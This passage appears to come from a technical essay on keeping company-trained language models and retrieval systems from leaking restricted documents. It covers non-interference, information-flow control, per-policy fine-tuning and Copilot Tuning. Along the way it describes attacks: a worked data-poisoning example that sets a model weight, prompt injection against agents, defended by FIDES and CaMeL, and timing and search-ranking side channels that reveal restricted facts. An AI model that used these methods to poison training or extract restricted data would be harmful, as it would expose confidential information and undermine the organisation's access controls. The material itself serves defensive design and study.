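Priya can still deduce restricted facts from documents she is allowed to read. Goguen and Meseguer excluded this case from the start. Suppose a planning note open to her states that the launch follows the June training course by one month. The assistant may infer the date from the note and answer "July", whatever the restricted text said. Such deductions are more likely with a model than with a search box, because a model can combine hints from thousands of documents that no employee would read together.

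Huang and Singh claim that no private module runs when a request lacks authorisation, and that training on private data leaves the public parameters unchanged. If both claims hold, private training data can't affect an unauthorised answer. The first claim alone wouldn't be enough, since restricted data could have altered the shared parameters. Huang and Singh note that neither claim implies that the public model lacks the knowledge or skill in question.

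The definition doesn't cover response time if the output is only text. A system could give Priya identical answers for D and D′ but take longer when the fraud rules are long, and she could measure the delay. The termination condition of Tiwari and colleagues covers where the text ends, not how long it takes to arrive. To include time, the definition must treat the output as a pair, text and delay, and require the distribution of pairs to be the same for D and D′. This is much harder to achieve in a running service, where users share hardware and caches.

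Non-interference doesn't make answers correct. An assistant that replies "June" to every question satisfies it, and so does an unmodified public model that has never seen any company data. A vendor can always achieve the property by giving up usefulness, so a buyer should ask for evidence of both non-interference and usefulness.

The definition also does not protect the question, because it compares answers to the same query x and lets the answer depend on x in any way. The people who run the service may be able to read Priya's questions in a log. If the company later trains on its users' questions, those questions become part of D and need labels like any other document.

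### Asking questions and holding the weights

Everything so far concerns an attacker who sees answers. Vanagas and colleagues limit their claims to this case, and they assume that the software correctly identifies each user and that no user can change the weights. Huang and Singh's attacker can write any prompt, imitate a privileged user, and exploit missing permission data or cached leftovers from earlier requests. This attacker can't touch the weights, the policy or the software.

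An attacker with a copy of the weights may be able to ignore the policy. Suppose one server holds separate parameters for every domain, and the software runs only those the user's policy allows. Priya's answers satisfy non-interference as long as she uses that software. If she copies the weights, she can run the fraud-detection parameters herself.

Protecting against this attacker requires the stronger condition that the weights she holds have the same distribution for D and D′. This holds if the company trained them on D_U alone, with random choices that don't depend on restricted data. She can then inspect the weights, fine-tune the model or ask it anything without learning about restricted data, because she computes everything from the weights and data she may read. Van der Maaten and Hannun describe a similar difference for differential privacy. With private training, the owner may release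 the parameters or answer any number of queries, while protection added at prediction time covers only a limited number of answers.

Wutschitz and colleagues assume the stronger attacker, who has full access to the model and its parameters. This suits their retrieval design, in which the model is trained only on public data and the private documents are stored separately. For separately fine-tuned models, this assumption can apply only to the models a user is entitled to. The fine-tuning design attaches a policy to each set of weights and adds a selection step before the models, which allows a request to use only weights that match its policy.

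Which attacker matters depends on where the model runs. If the assistant runs on a company server, most employees can only ask it questions, though administrators can copy the weights. If it runs on engineers' laptops, every engineer has the weights. A company should therefore give access to the weights only to people who may read every document the model was trained on.

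## How this differs from information-flow control in ordinary software

Information-flow control is the general name for methods that limit which inputs of a system may influence which outputs. For ordinary code, researchers have developed three main ways to enforce non-interference: check the program before it runs, attach labels to its data while it runs, or run it several times. A two-line program is enough to compare them. As before, `high` is secret, `low` is public, and the final value of `low` reveals whether the secret is above 5:

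```
low := 0
if high > 5 then low := 1
```

### Checking the program before it runs

Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, built a type system, a set of rules that a compiler applies to the text of a program. The rules stop secret information from reaching public variables, much as ordinary type rules stop a programmer from adding a number to a word. Every variable has a fixed security class, here H for secret and L for public, and L is below H. In an assignment, the value's class must be at or below the variable's class. Inside an `if`, the program may assign only to variables whose class is at or above the condition's class, because anyone who sees the effect of the assignment learns something about the condition.

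In the example, the condition reads `high`, so its class is H. The branch assigns to `low`, whose class is L. The checker therefore rejects the program without using the value of `high`.

Denning proposed such checks in the 1970s with only informal arguments that they worked. Volpano and colleagues proved that every program that passes the checks satisfies the two-run form of non-interference, as long as both runs finish.

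The checker also rejects some harmless programs. If the second line were `if high > 5 then low := 0`, then `low` would be 0 after every run, but the checker would still reject the program because its rules depend only on which variable the branch changes. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) notes that no method can detect violations precisely, whether it analyses the program's text or monitors its execution.

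### Tracking labels while the program runs

A run-time tracker attaches a label to each value and combines the labels as the program computes, so the sum of a public and a secret number is labeled secret. Indirect flows are harder to track because each run executes only one branch of a conditional.

Suppose the secret is 7. The branch runs, and the tracker relabels `low` as secret because it changed under a secret condition. If the secret is 3, the branch doesn't run, and `low` stays public. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, describe such a variable as partially leaked, since its label depends on the secret. Two more lines are enough to exploit this. The attacker puts `copy := 1` at the start and `if low = 0 then copy := 0` at the end:

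| Secret | `low` | Label of `low` | `copy` | Label of `copy` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | secret | 1 | public |
| 3 | 0 | public | 0 | public |

The tracker labels `copy` public in both runs, although its value reveals whether the secret is above 5. The no-sensitive-upgrade check prevents this by halting any program that tries to change a public variable under a secret condition. The example now stops at `low := 1` when the secret is 7 and finishes when it is 3. Anyone who notices the program stopped still learns that the secret is above 5.

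A tracker can also keep a single label for the whole computation. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) describes LIO, a system that does this. LIO's current label rises to cover everything the computation has observed and restricts what it may change afterwards. Once the example program has read `high`, it may no longer write to `low`, whichever branch it takes.

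### Running the program once per level

Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, run an unmodified program once for each security level. The public run receives a default value in place of the secret, and only this run may produce public output. The secret run receives the real value, but the system discards its public output.

With a default of 0, the public run of the example always ends with `low` = 0. The secret run may end with `low` = 1, but no public observer sees that. Nobody has to analyse the branch, because the public run never receives the secret value and so can't leak it.

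Multi-execution leaves a program's behaviour unchanged if the program is already secure and finishes, and it changes the behaviour of a leaky program instead of rejecting it. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, all known techniques that enforce non-interference without false alarms rely on some form of multi-execution.

Devriese and Piessens tested the method with two levels in a JavaScript engine on a two-core computer. Running the levels one after the other generally took at least twice as long as a normal run. Running them in parallel took 2% to 25% longer on most benchmarks and used 50% to 100% more memory. One benchmark with many slow inputs and outputs finished sooner than normal because the two runs could wait at the same time.

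### One training step with labels

A model with a single weight w, which predicts w × x for an input x, illustrates what label tracking does. A batch contains one example from each of two domains. The payments example, open to Priya and Olga, has x = 1 and a correct answer y = 4. The fraud example, open only to Felix, has x = 2 and y = 9, which stands for the €9,000 threshold.

Training reduces half the squared error, ½(wx − y)². The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction, is x(wx − y) for each example. Let w start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, training subtracts a tenth of the average gradient:

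payments: 1 × (0 − 4) = −4

fraud: 2 × (0 − 9) = −18

new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−4 − 18)/2 = 1.1

If the threshold were €5,000, the fraud gradient would be −10 and the new weight would be 0.7. Anyone who knows the other numbers can recover the threshold from the weight, because y = 10w − 2, where w is the new weight and y is the threshold in thousands of euros.

The weight depends on both examples, so only people who may read both may read the weight. After one step, Priya, Olga and Felix may no longer use the model. If the company had an auditor with access to everything, she would be the model's only permitted user.

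The next step spreads the restriction to other weights. Suppose the model also has a weight v, which the engineers froze at 0 during the first step, and now predicts wx + vz from inputs x and z. The new batch is one example from the style guide, which all three may read, with x = z = 1 and y = 3. The gradient for v is z(wx + vz − y) = 1.1 − 3 = −1.9, so v becomes 0.19. If the threshold had been €5,000, w would have been 0.7 and v would have become 0.23.

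v reveals the fraud threshold even though its only training example was open to everyone. In a large network, the correction to each weight depends on the model's prediction, which depends on the other weights. Within a few training steps, the tracker therefore restricts every shared weight to people who may read the entire training set, and the same restriction applies to every answer. LIO's current label would rise in the same way.

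The tracker is correct, since the restricted example did change both weights, but the result is useless to a company whose staff have different permissions. A label records that data may have influenced a weight, not how much, so one restricted example in a billion restricts the weight as much as one in two. Relaxing the requirement means measuring the influence, which differential privacy does.

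A type system gives the same result before training starts. The line `w := w - 0.1 * gradient(batch)` assigns a value computed from every domain, so `w` must have the highest class. A later line, `answer := model(w, query)`, fails the check for Priya because her answer has a lower class.

The program passes if each domain has its own weights. Training on the payments code changes only w₂, and training on the fraud rules changes only w₄. Priya's answer is computed from w₁, w₂ and w₃. Designs with one expert per domain rely on this separation.

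### One model per policy is multi-execution

Secure multi-execution also has a direct counterpart in training. The company runs the whole procedure, from training to answering, once per access policy, each time leaving out the domains that the policy excludes. Priya's model trains on d₁, d₂ and d₃, Felix's on d₁, d₃ and d₄, and Olga's on d₁ and d₂. This is the design of Wutschitz and colleagues in which models are fine-tuned separately.

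| Secure multi-execution | One model per policy |
|---|---|
| Security level | Access policy |
| Default value replaces a secret input | Training leaves out a restricted domain |
| Only the run at a given level writes that level's output | Only the model for the user's policy answers |
| A higher run reuses inputs that a lower run has read | A model may start from weights trained on part of its permitted data |

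Reusing inputs solves a practical problem in software. If a program asks the user to confirm something, each run would ask separately, so Devriese and Piessens pass the reply from the lower run to the higher ones. Models can similarly share training work. Every model can start from the same public weights, and Priya's could start from Olga's because Priya may read everything Olga may, but starting Olga's model from Priya's would leak d₃.

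Missing inputs cause less trouble in training than in software. A JavaScript program that receives `undefined` instead of an email may do something senseless, and Devriese and Piessens give examples of runs that wait forever. A model trained without the fraud rules is just less able to answer questions about fraud.

The JavaScript benchmarks needed only two runs, but m domains allow up to 2ᵐ policies, so this design can become impractical.

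### What changes when the secret is training data

In the two-line program, the secret is a variable, and the code that handles it is public. Training makes the secret part of the code. Suppose an engineer runs the type checker on a trained model, written as an ordinary program with its weights as constants. The rules of Volpano and colleagues let a constant have any class, including public, because a program's constants normally contain no secrets. The model therefore passes the check, even though it can reveal the threshold. The checker would also accept `if amount > 9000` in a public file, even if the programmer got the number from the fraud rules.

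The two-run test takes much more computation for a trained model than for an ordinary program. A tester can change the variable that holds a program's secret and run it again, often in well under a second, but to test a model she has to change the dataset and repeat the training.

Unlike ordinary software, a trained network has no readable branches. Devriese and Piessens give the example of a webmail script that copies a message's text into an image's address, so that loading the image sends the text to an outside server. An analyst can point to the lines responsible. A typical network applies the same additions and multiplications to every question, and what it learned about a subject such as fraud is spread across its weights. An analysis of which values depend on which can therefore show only that the answer depends on all the weights.

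Some networks choose which parameters to run, and that choice can leak information. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives a software example in which the secret is used only as a position in a list. The program writes a 1 at that position in a list of zeros, then loops through the list to find the 1 and outputs its position. Similarly, if restricted data helped determine which parameters the network used to answer Priya's question, her answer could reveal something about that data even if every parameter used was open to her.

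The policy is also set at a different time. In the type system, the class of every variable is fixed before the program runs. In Tiwari and colleagues' setting, each query comes with its own policy, so one trained system may answer Priya under one policy and Felix under another a second later.

A proof of non-interference must rest on the architecture and the training pipeline. Tiwari and colleagues train their experts in a loop that calls train(dⱼ) for each domain and stores the result as eⱼ. A reviewer can confirm that eⱼ was trained only on dⱼ without understanding what eⱼ learned. The reviewer also has to check the code that loads the files, looks up the user's policy and combines the chosen parameters. If the loader puts a fraud file in the payments folder, the proof no longer applies, and looking at the weights is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

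Random choices complicate the proof in both settings. Volpano and colleagues point out that their theorem fails if a program may assign a random number to a public variable, because two runs from the same state can then end differently. The definitions for models avoid this problem by comparing distributions or fixing the random seed.

### Declassification, termination and timing

Many useful programs have to reveal something about a secret. A login page, for example, tells the visitor whether a password is correct. The programmer can mark that one result for release and keep the password itself secret. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the method to allow this kind of deliberate release, called declassification.

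With shared weights, the company has no equivalent way to release a single fact, because giving Priya a jointly trained model declassifies all its training data. Wutschitz and colleagues also treat training with differential privacy as declassification. Once the operator considers the guarantee strong enough, the weights become available to everyone. With separate parameters, the company can release less at a time. It can give Priya access to the fraud parameters without changing Olga's access, although Priya then gets the whole domain rather than one rule from it.

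Whether a program finishes can reveal a secret too. A program that loops forever when the secret is above 5, and otherwise prints "done", leaks one bit without assigning the secret to any variable. The theorem of Volpano and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it compares only runs that finish. Secure multi-execution does cover this case, because the public run never receives the secret.

Comparing distributions over a language model's answers already covers termination, because the model ends an answer with a token that has a probability like any other.

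Restricted data can also influence a model through the training loop. Engineers often stop training when the model no longer improves on a held-out sample of text. For Priya's model, that sample and any data used for tuning must come from the data she can access.

Timing can leak secrets in a similar way. Devriese and Piessens show a program that runs a loop of 10,000 steps only if a secret is set, and measures its own running time to find out whether it is set. To prevent this, they require that a lower-level run never wait for a higher-level one, for instance by running the lower level first.

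Neither order of running Priya's and Felix's requests is safe, because each of them may read data that the other may not. If Felix's request always waits for Priya's, he could learn from the delay how long hers took, which may depend on the payments code. A service whose guarantee covers timing would need to run their requests on separate hardware or in fixed time slots, and would lose much of the saving from shared machines.

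### Keeping untrusted data out of trusted answers

The same rules can protect data from corruption. Volpano and colleagues replace "public" with "trusted" and "secret" with "untrusted". Untrusted data then may not influence trusted variables, though the reverse is allowed. If `high` is a number from an anonymous web form and `low` is a setting the company relies on, the checker rejects the two-line program for the same reason as before.

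For a model, the corresponding attack is data poisoning, in which someone adds training examples to change what the model does. Suppose Felix's example in the training step came from a page that anyone may edit. An attacker could then use the equation y = 10w − 2 to choose the weight. To set w to 5, he would submit an example with x = 2 and y = 48. Large models have far more weights and examples, so an attacker rarely has such exact control, but he still has a way to influence every answer because all answers depend on the same weights.

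A company can use the same designs that protect confidentiality to achieve the integrity version of non-interference. It trains separate parameters on trusted and untrusted domains, and uses only those trained on trusted domains for important answers. If the company wants both guarantees, Priya's answers may draw only on data that she may read and that the company trusts, which leaves less data available.

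The public base model is a bigger obstacle to integrity than to confidentiality. Its training data is mostly web text, which everyone may read. But because anyone can publish on the web, a strict integrity policy must treat the base model, and everything fine-tuned from it, as untrusted. A company can realistically claim only that its own untrusted documents don't affect trusted answers. This guarantee is still useful if outsiders can edit some of those documents.

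People can also review untrusted material and mark it as trusted, which is the integrity counterpart of declassification. Volpano and colleagues discuss a proposed `trust` operation that does this in a program. They conclude that their theorem no longer holds with this operation and that it is hard to say what the analysis still guarantees. Trusting a training document after review poses the same problem, because the guarantee then depends on the quality of the review.

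### Label tracking for AI agents

Label tracking does work in the software around a model, though not inside the model itself. Two systems from 2025, FIDES (Microsoft) and CaMeL (Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich), use it for AI agents, which are language models that can call tools such as email or a calendar. They defend mainly against prompt injection, in which a document or message contains instructions that the agent may follow as if they came from its user.

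FIDES labels the data an agent handles for confidentiality and integrity, and checks the labels against a policy before allowing a tool call. It can store an untrusted document in a variable and give the planning model only the variable's name, so the document's text can't influence the plan. In CaMeL, one model writes a small program from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the policy before each tool call.

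Both systems work at run time on labelled inputs, so they resemble the tracking methods for ordinary software much more than training does. An agent that reads a restricted document taints its current conversation, but the next conversation can start without that document. A weight, by contrast, keeps its label unless the model is retrained without the restricted data.

FIDES and CaMeL don't track information stored in the model's weights. Suppose the company fine-tunes the agent's model on the fraud rules, and Priya asks for the threshold without any document open. Her question is the only input, so the tracker allows the answer even if it contains the €9,000 figure the model memorized in training. Conversely, a model that satisfies non-interference for its training data can still follow a malicious instruction in an email.

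A company that needs both protections can label the weights like any other input, using the policy that Wutschitz and colleagues attach to each fine-tuned model. A model trained on d₁ and d₂ would carry the label {Priya, Olga}, so the tracker would block its output from going to Felix, whatever documents the agent had opened.

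## Separate models, commonly readable data, or retrieval

A company can achieve non-interference with ordinary models if it controls which documents each one receives. It can use a public model as it is, train a separate model for each access policy, or train one model for a group on documents that every member may read. It can also skip training on its documents and retrieve the permitted ones when a user asks a question. Each design satisfies f(x, D, U) = f(x, D_U, U), so restricted documents can't affect the answers. The designs differ in cost and in how much of the permitted data a user benefits from.

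### A model with no company data

An untrained public model g gives the answer g(x). The dataset D doesn't appear in that expression, so changing D can't change the answer. One copy serves everyone, and nobody has to update it when permissions change.

The assistant also has no information about the company. The definition allows Priya to supply some by pasting the payments code into her question, and retrieval automates the pasting.

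### One model per policy

Wutschitz and colleagues write the design with one model per policy as:

f(x, D, U) = g_θ(D_U)(x)

Here θ(D_U) denotes the weights after fine-tuning the public model on D_U. When a question arrives, software looks up who will see the answer and selects the matching model. The formula depends on the dataset only through D_U, so the property holds as long as the tuning decisions and random choices also don't depend on restricted data.

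The example company, with three users and four domains, needs three models if everyone works alone. Allowing shared sessions raises the number to five, because the seven possible groups of one to three people have five different policies: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1}. Some shared sessions need no new model; for example, Priya and Olga can use Olga's model when they work together.

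Training separate models repeats a lot of work. The style guide and build scripts (d₁) go into all five models, the payments code and tests (d₂) into two, the transaction format (d₃) into three and the fraud rules (d₄) into one. That makes eleven rounds of training on a domain, compared with four for a single shared model. If a company built a model for each of the 2ᵐ possible policies, each domain would go into half of the models. With ten domains, the company would train on each one 512 times.

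Updates have the same problem. A new version of the style guide makes all five models outdated, while a change to the fraud rules affects only Felix's model.

Storage is easier to reduce. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 500 full copies take 7,000 gigabytes. If the company instead trains adapters with 1% as many parameters, 500 adapters take 70 gigabytes, plus 14 gigabytes for one copy of the public model. But adapters don't reduce the number of training runs.

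Wutschitz and colleagues consider the design impractical for large groups of users but say it may suit an organisation whose permissions rarely change. A firm with six departments that reorganises once a year could probably manage it.

### One model for a group

The company can save training runs by giving users a model trained on only part of what they may read. For a group W, it can train one model on D_W, the documents that everyone in W may read. Any member of W may use this model, because each member may read all of its training data.

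If W is the whole company, everybody gets the same model, but its training data contains only documents open to all staff. In the example, those are the style guide and the build scripts. A model for a smaller group can learn from more documents but serves fewer people. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between entity coverage (the share of users who get the model) and document coverage (the share of documents it learns from).

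When an administrator names the group, software can find D_W in a single pass through the documents' reader lists.

#### Choosing the group automatically

When the administrator names nobody, Bhatt and colleagues treat the choice as a graph problem. Each document and each user is a dot, and a line joins each user to every document that user may read. A biclique is a set of documents and a set of users in which every user is joined to every document. All of those users may read all of those documents, which is the condition for training a model on the documents and giving it to the users.

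To compare bicliques, Bhatt and colleagues count the lines, which means multiplying the number of documents by the number of users. Suppose A, B and C may read three documents, A and B may read another two, and only A may read a sixth:

| Users who get the model | Documents in training | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 | 9 |
| A and B | 5 | 10 |
| A | 6 | 6 |

The highest score is 10, so A and B get a model trained on five documents. C gets no fine-tuned model, despite having access to three of the five. The company could train a second model for C on those three, but that would bring it closer to having one model per policy. The method also allows the company to set a minimum number of users. With a minimum of three, the choice with 9 lines has the highest score.

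The score is a crude measure of usefulness. A canteen menu counts as much as a design specification, and if the graph has one dot for a mailing list with 500 subscribers, they count as one user. Bhatt and colleagues mention weights for important users and documents as a possible extension.

Finding the best biclique is hard because even thirty users form more than a billion sets to consider. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Exact search methods are slow on dense graphs, which Bhatt and colleagues say are common in companies.

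Their heuristic tries only the reader lists that already exist:

1. Take one of the distinct reader lists as the set of users.
2. Collect every document that all of those users may read.
3. Add any other user who may read all of the collected documents.
4. Discard the result if it has too few users or documents.
5. Repeat for every other list and keep the result with the most lines.

When the lists contain individual users, step 3 never adds anyone, because one of the collected documents is open to exactly the users on the starting list. The running time is roughly proportional to the number of distinct lists times the number of documents. With 200 lists and a million documents, a computer can quickly do the roughly 200 million comparisons required.

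In the table's example, the heuristic tries all three lists and finds the best answer. It always does so when the best set of users is itself a reader list, but it can miss the best answer otherwise. Suppose five documents are open to A, B and C, and five others to A, B and D. The heuristic scores 15 for either list. Training on all ten documents for A and B would score 20, but no document is open to exactly A and B, so the heuristic never tries that pair. Such a miss makes the model less useful but no less safe, because the heuristic still returns a biclique.

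Automatic scoring can still violate strict non-interference, as Felix's five extra documents showed. Naming the group in advance avoids this, if the administrator doesn't base the choice on restricted documents.

### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft uses this approach in Copilot Tuning, a service for fine-tuning the models behind its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Bhatt and colleagues write that the product includes their initial solution. *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* (Chandra, 2025) announced the service in May 2025 and promised that the software checks whether the people who can use a model match those who can read its training data.

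In the version Microsoft describes for Copilot Studio, an employee selects files from SharePoint, the company's document store, and names the security groups that should have access to the model. The software leaves out any file those groups can't read. It also suggests other groups that would allow more files into training. Only members of the chosen groups may use the model in their agents.

The employee also writes instructions for the training, and subject experts review generated examples before training starts. Both affect the weights. If an expert with wider access than the chosen groups types a restricted figure into an instruction or a correction, a filter on files won't catch it. Under the equation, instructions and corrections also have to come from what the groups may read.

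#### Release status

Copilot Tuning began as an early-access programme for customers with thousands of Copilot licences. A Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning* gives April 2026 as the start of a public preview, still limited to organisations with at least 5,000 licences.

Microsoft then decided to rebuild the service. According to a later notice in itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, new tuning stops by 20 August 2026, but agents that already use fine-tuned models keep running. The replacement is scheduled for public preview in September 2026 and general availability in December.

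Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced a related service in private preview in June. Microsoft makes the same promise for this service, that only people who could see the underlying data can use a model built from it.

#### When permissions change after training

The promise is easiest to keep on the day of training. Copilot Tuning trains on a copy of the selected files, and Microsoft states in its administrator guide that the copy keeps the permissions the files had when it was made. Later edits to the files have no effect until somebody retrains the model. Retention and data-loss prevention rules for the original files don't apply to the copy.

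Access to the model depends on membership in the security group. In its troubleshooting advice, Microsoft tells users who can't see a model that an administrator may need to add them to the group. A new member therefore gets the existing model without retraining, and someone who leaves the group should lose access.

Whether this is safe depends on how the company shared the training files. If it shared them with the same security group, a new member is allowed to read the files as well as use the model. But if it shared a file with each member by name, a new member could use a model trained on a file she isn't allowed to open. The administrator guide doesn't explain how the filter treats files shared by name, so a buyer should ask.

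A file can also become restricted after training. If the payments team loses access to a file, a model already trained on it doesn't change, and the team keeps the model unless somebody withdraws it. Microsoft recommends treating each model as a copy of its training data. This is sound advice, because a company that removes someone's access to a file would also want to know who still has a copy.

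Finally, an agent's owner can change who may use it at any time. A buyer should find out whether the software repeats its permission check after each change. If it doesn't, a careless change to the sharing settings could give people access to a model trained on data they aren't allowed to read.

### Retrieval under permissions

Wutschitz and colleagues write the retrieval design as:

f(x, D, U) = g_θ(x, D_U)

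The weights θ are trained on public data, and the model receives the permitted documents as input. Suppose Priya asks how the payments code handles refunds. The system first excludes every document she may not read. A search component called a retriever then turns her question and each passage of the remaining documents into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The system picks the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, puts them before the question and sends both to the model.

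Every step uses either public weights or documents Priya may read, so the equation holds. One model serves everybody. If the company withdraws her access to a document, the system can leave it out from her next question onward, without retraining.

Retrieval also makes it easier to tell where an answer came from. Wutschitz and colleagues define a source of an answer as any part of the dataset that would have produced the same output on its own. For a retrieval system, that can be the few documents it fetched. For a fine-tuned model, the smallest source anyone can safely name is the whole training set. The difference matters to someone like Alice, who has to decide whether a draft reveals too much to its recipient.

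Retrieval makes each answer slower, because the system must search, check permissions and process a longer input. The model also can't use a relevant passage if the retriever misses it.

### The 2023 comparison

Wutschitz and colleagues tested these designs with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on the scientific articles they had labelled by author. They gave the model the first part of an abstract and measured its perplexity on the rest.

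For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the main text of every article, including articles that a given author couldn't read. They meant this as an upper limit on what a single private model could achieve, not as a safe design. For retrieval, they used a ready-made public retriever and added the passages it found to the prompt. These are the results on 1,926 articles from the publisher Elsevier, with 10% of the abstract as the prompt:

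| Data available to the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (public model) | 10.9 |
| All articles, by fine-tuning | 10.6 |
| Everything the authors may read, by retrieval | 7.79 |
| The authors' other articles, by retrieval | 9.71 |
| A random author's articles, by retrieval | 11.2 |

Permitted retrieval did much better than fine-tuning on everything, although the fine-tuned model had learned from far more text. But the 7.79 overstates the benefit for most real work, because the authors are allowed to read the article itself, and an abstract largely restates its article. The 9.71 better reflects the situation of someone starting a new document with only earlier work to draw on, and it is still clearly better than fine-tuning.

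In the last row, the model did slightly worse with irrelevant passages than with none. A user whose permitted documents have little to do with her question may therefore be better off with the public model.

On a second collection, of open-access preprints, fine-tuning on everything raised perplexity from 12.6 to 13.9, while retrieval from the authors' other articles lowered it to 10.6.

The comparison with one model per policy is much smaller, because Wutschitz and colleagues had the resources for only 50 randomly chosen abstracts. For each one, they fine-tuned a model on the documents its authors could read:

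| Design, with 10% of the abstract as prompt | Elsevier | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on everything | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Fine-tuned on permitted documents | 8.50 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval from permitted documents | 8.42 | 8.45 |

A difference of 0.08 on 50 abstracts could easily be chance, so the two permission-respecting designs are level on the Elsevier articles. Retrieval is well ahead on the preprints. Perhaps more surprisingly, a model trained on a handful of relevant articles did much better than one trained on all the articles. At least in this task, respecting permissions did not hurt performance, because the permitted documents were also the relevant ones. Priya may get a worse answer if the document that answers her question belongs to another team.

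#### How far the result applies today

This experiment is dated. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, and current models accept a hundred times as many, so retrieval can supply far more text. Fine-tuning has also changed. Wutschitz and colleagues trained on plain article text, whereas Microsoft now describes training on high-quality examples of the task, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well against a set of criteria. These changes could favor either retrieval or fine-tuning.

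The task also suited retrieval, because completing an abstract mostly requires specific content from one article, which a search can find. The 2023 experiment didn't test tasks like drafting contracts in a firm's usual form, which requires patterns from hundreds of documents.

Microsoft has published a more recent figure for its own human-resources department, where successful task completion rose from 13% to 87% with Frontier Tuning. This is weak evidence about retrieval, because Frontier Tuning changes the model, its instructions and the software around it together, and Microsoft gives no result for retrieval on the same tasks. Microsoft is also reporting on its own product.

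A company can settle the question for its own work by running a few hundred real tasks from one group with retrieval alone, with a model fine-tuned on what the group may read, and with both. All three setups must use the same documents, and the training data must not include the test tasks.

### Where retrieval can still leak

The equation for retrieval assumes that only D_U influences the search. A real search system often uses the rest of the corpus as well, and that can change which permitted passages reach the model.

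#### Ranking statistics

Many search engines give rare words more weight than common ones. A standard formula for a word's weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the company has 1,000 documents and Priya may read 100 of them. She searches for "Heron refund", where Heron is the code name of a project. Among the documents she may read, 5 mention Heron and 10 mention refunds. Another 40 documents that she may not read also mention refunds.

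If the engine counts words over the whole corpus, the weights depend on how many restricted documents mention Heron:

| Restricted documents that mention Heron | Weight of "Heron" | Weight of "refund" | Which document ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ln(1000/5) = 5.3 | ln(1000/50) = 3.0 | One that mentions only Heron |
| 195 | ln(1000/200) = 1.6 | ln(1000/50) = 3.0 | One that mentions only refunds |

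Priya sees only documents she may read, but she can infer from their order whether Heron is a major project elsewhere in the company. If the assistant passes only the top document to the model, the order also affects her answer. She could make the inference more precise by adding her own test documents and comparing Heron with other words whose frequency she knows.

The company can prevent this by computing the weights from a fixed public corpus or from D_U alone. With D_U, the weights in this example are ln(100/5) = 3.0 and ln(100/10) = 2.3, whatever the restricted documents contain. Using D_U requires either a separate set of counts for each policy or some extra computation for each question.

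#### Filtering too late

Some systems search the whole corpus and then delete the results that the user isn't allowed to read. Suppose the system keeps the top five passages, and three of them come from the fraud rules. Priya's model then receives only two passages, but it would have received five if the fraud rules had covered other subjects. The shorter answer can reveal that restricted documents on her subject exist, and she can learn roughly what they cover by asking more questions.

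Excluding restricted documents before the search avoids the problem. Continuing down the ranked list until the system finds five permitted passages also avoids it, as long as the search is exact and restricted documents don't affect the scores.

Large collections often use approximate search, which compares the question with only a fraction of the passages. The index links similar passages, and the search follows the links. If one index covers the whole corpus, the search may reach a permitted passage only through a restricted one. Removing the restricted passage could then change what Priya gets. Separate indexes for each domain avoid this but require one search per permitted domain. Wutschitz and colleagues list search that takes permissions into account as future work, mainly for speed.

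#### A trained retriever

A company may train the retriever on its own documents, or on records of what employees searched for and opened. The retriever's weights then depend on restricted data.

Suppose the retriever learns from the fraud team's searches to associate questions about held transfers with the figure €9,000. When Priya asks why a transfer is on hold, the retriever brings up a comment in the transaction format that mentions this amount. She is allowed to read the comment, but without the fraud team's searches she would have had no reason to connect it with her question. The assistant has told her how fraud detection works, even though it cited only a document she is allowed to read.

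The retriever in the 2023 experiment was trained on public data, so it had no such leak. A company that wants a better one can train it on commonly readable documents or, as with any other fine-tuned model, restrict it to people who may read all of its training data. Frontier Tuning produces both tuned models and embeddings. Microsoft's promise about access refers to the models, so a customer should ask whether it also covers the embeddings.

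### Why train at all

Despite these results, a company might still fine-tune a model, and one reason is speed. Code suggestions have to appear while an engineer types, and GitHub says it moved to fine-tuned models because retrieval, though effective for chat, didn't meet the performance demands of real-time completion. The company's assistant for Priya and her colleagues is also a real-time code completion tool.

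Retrieval also takes more computation. If it adds 4,000 tokens to each of 100,000 daily requests, the model processes 400 million extra tokens a day. Bhatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can reduce the context a model needs. They also argue that fine-tuning embeds knowledge of a field more effectively than retrieval does, but they cite a 2024 case study on agriculture and report no measurements of their own.

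Fine-tuning is also better than retrieval for habits that aren't described in any single document. Ten retrieved passages may show how one team names its functions, but training on the whole repository uses thousands of examples. Microsoft recommends Copilot Tuning for documents that must follow a set structure and for expert questions where it considers retrieval alone insufficient.

Bhatt and colleagues see retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning, and the two designs do combine safely. Train a model on what a group W may read, and let a user or smaller group U within W retrieve from everything U may read:

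f(x, D, U) = g_θ(D_W)(x, D_U), where U is part of W

Since U is part of W, D_W is part of D_U. Deleting the documents closed to U therefore changes neither the training data nor the documents available for retrieval, so the answers stay the same as long as the company chose W without using restricted data.

In the example, the company could fine-tune one model on the payments code, the tests and the two common documents, and give it to Priya and Olga. Priya's assistant would also retrieve from the transaction format, but Olga's could not. When Felix joins the session, the system would have to switch to a model trained only on documents he can read too.

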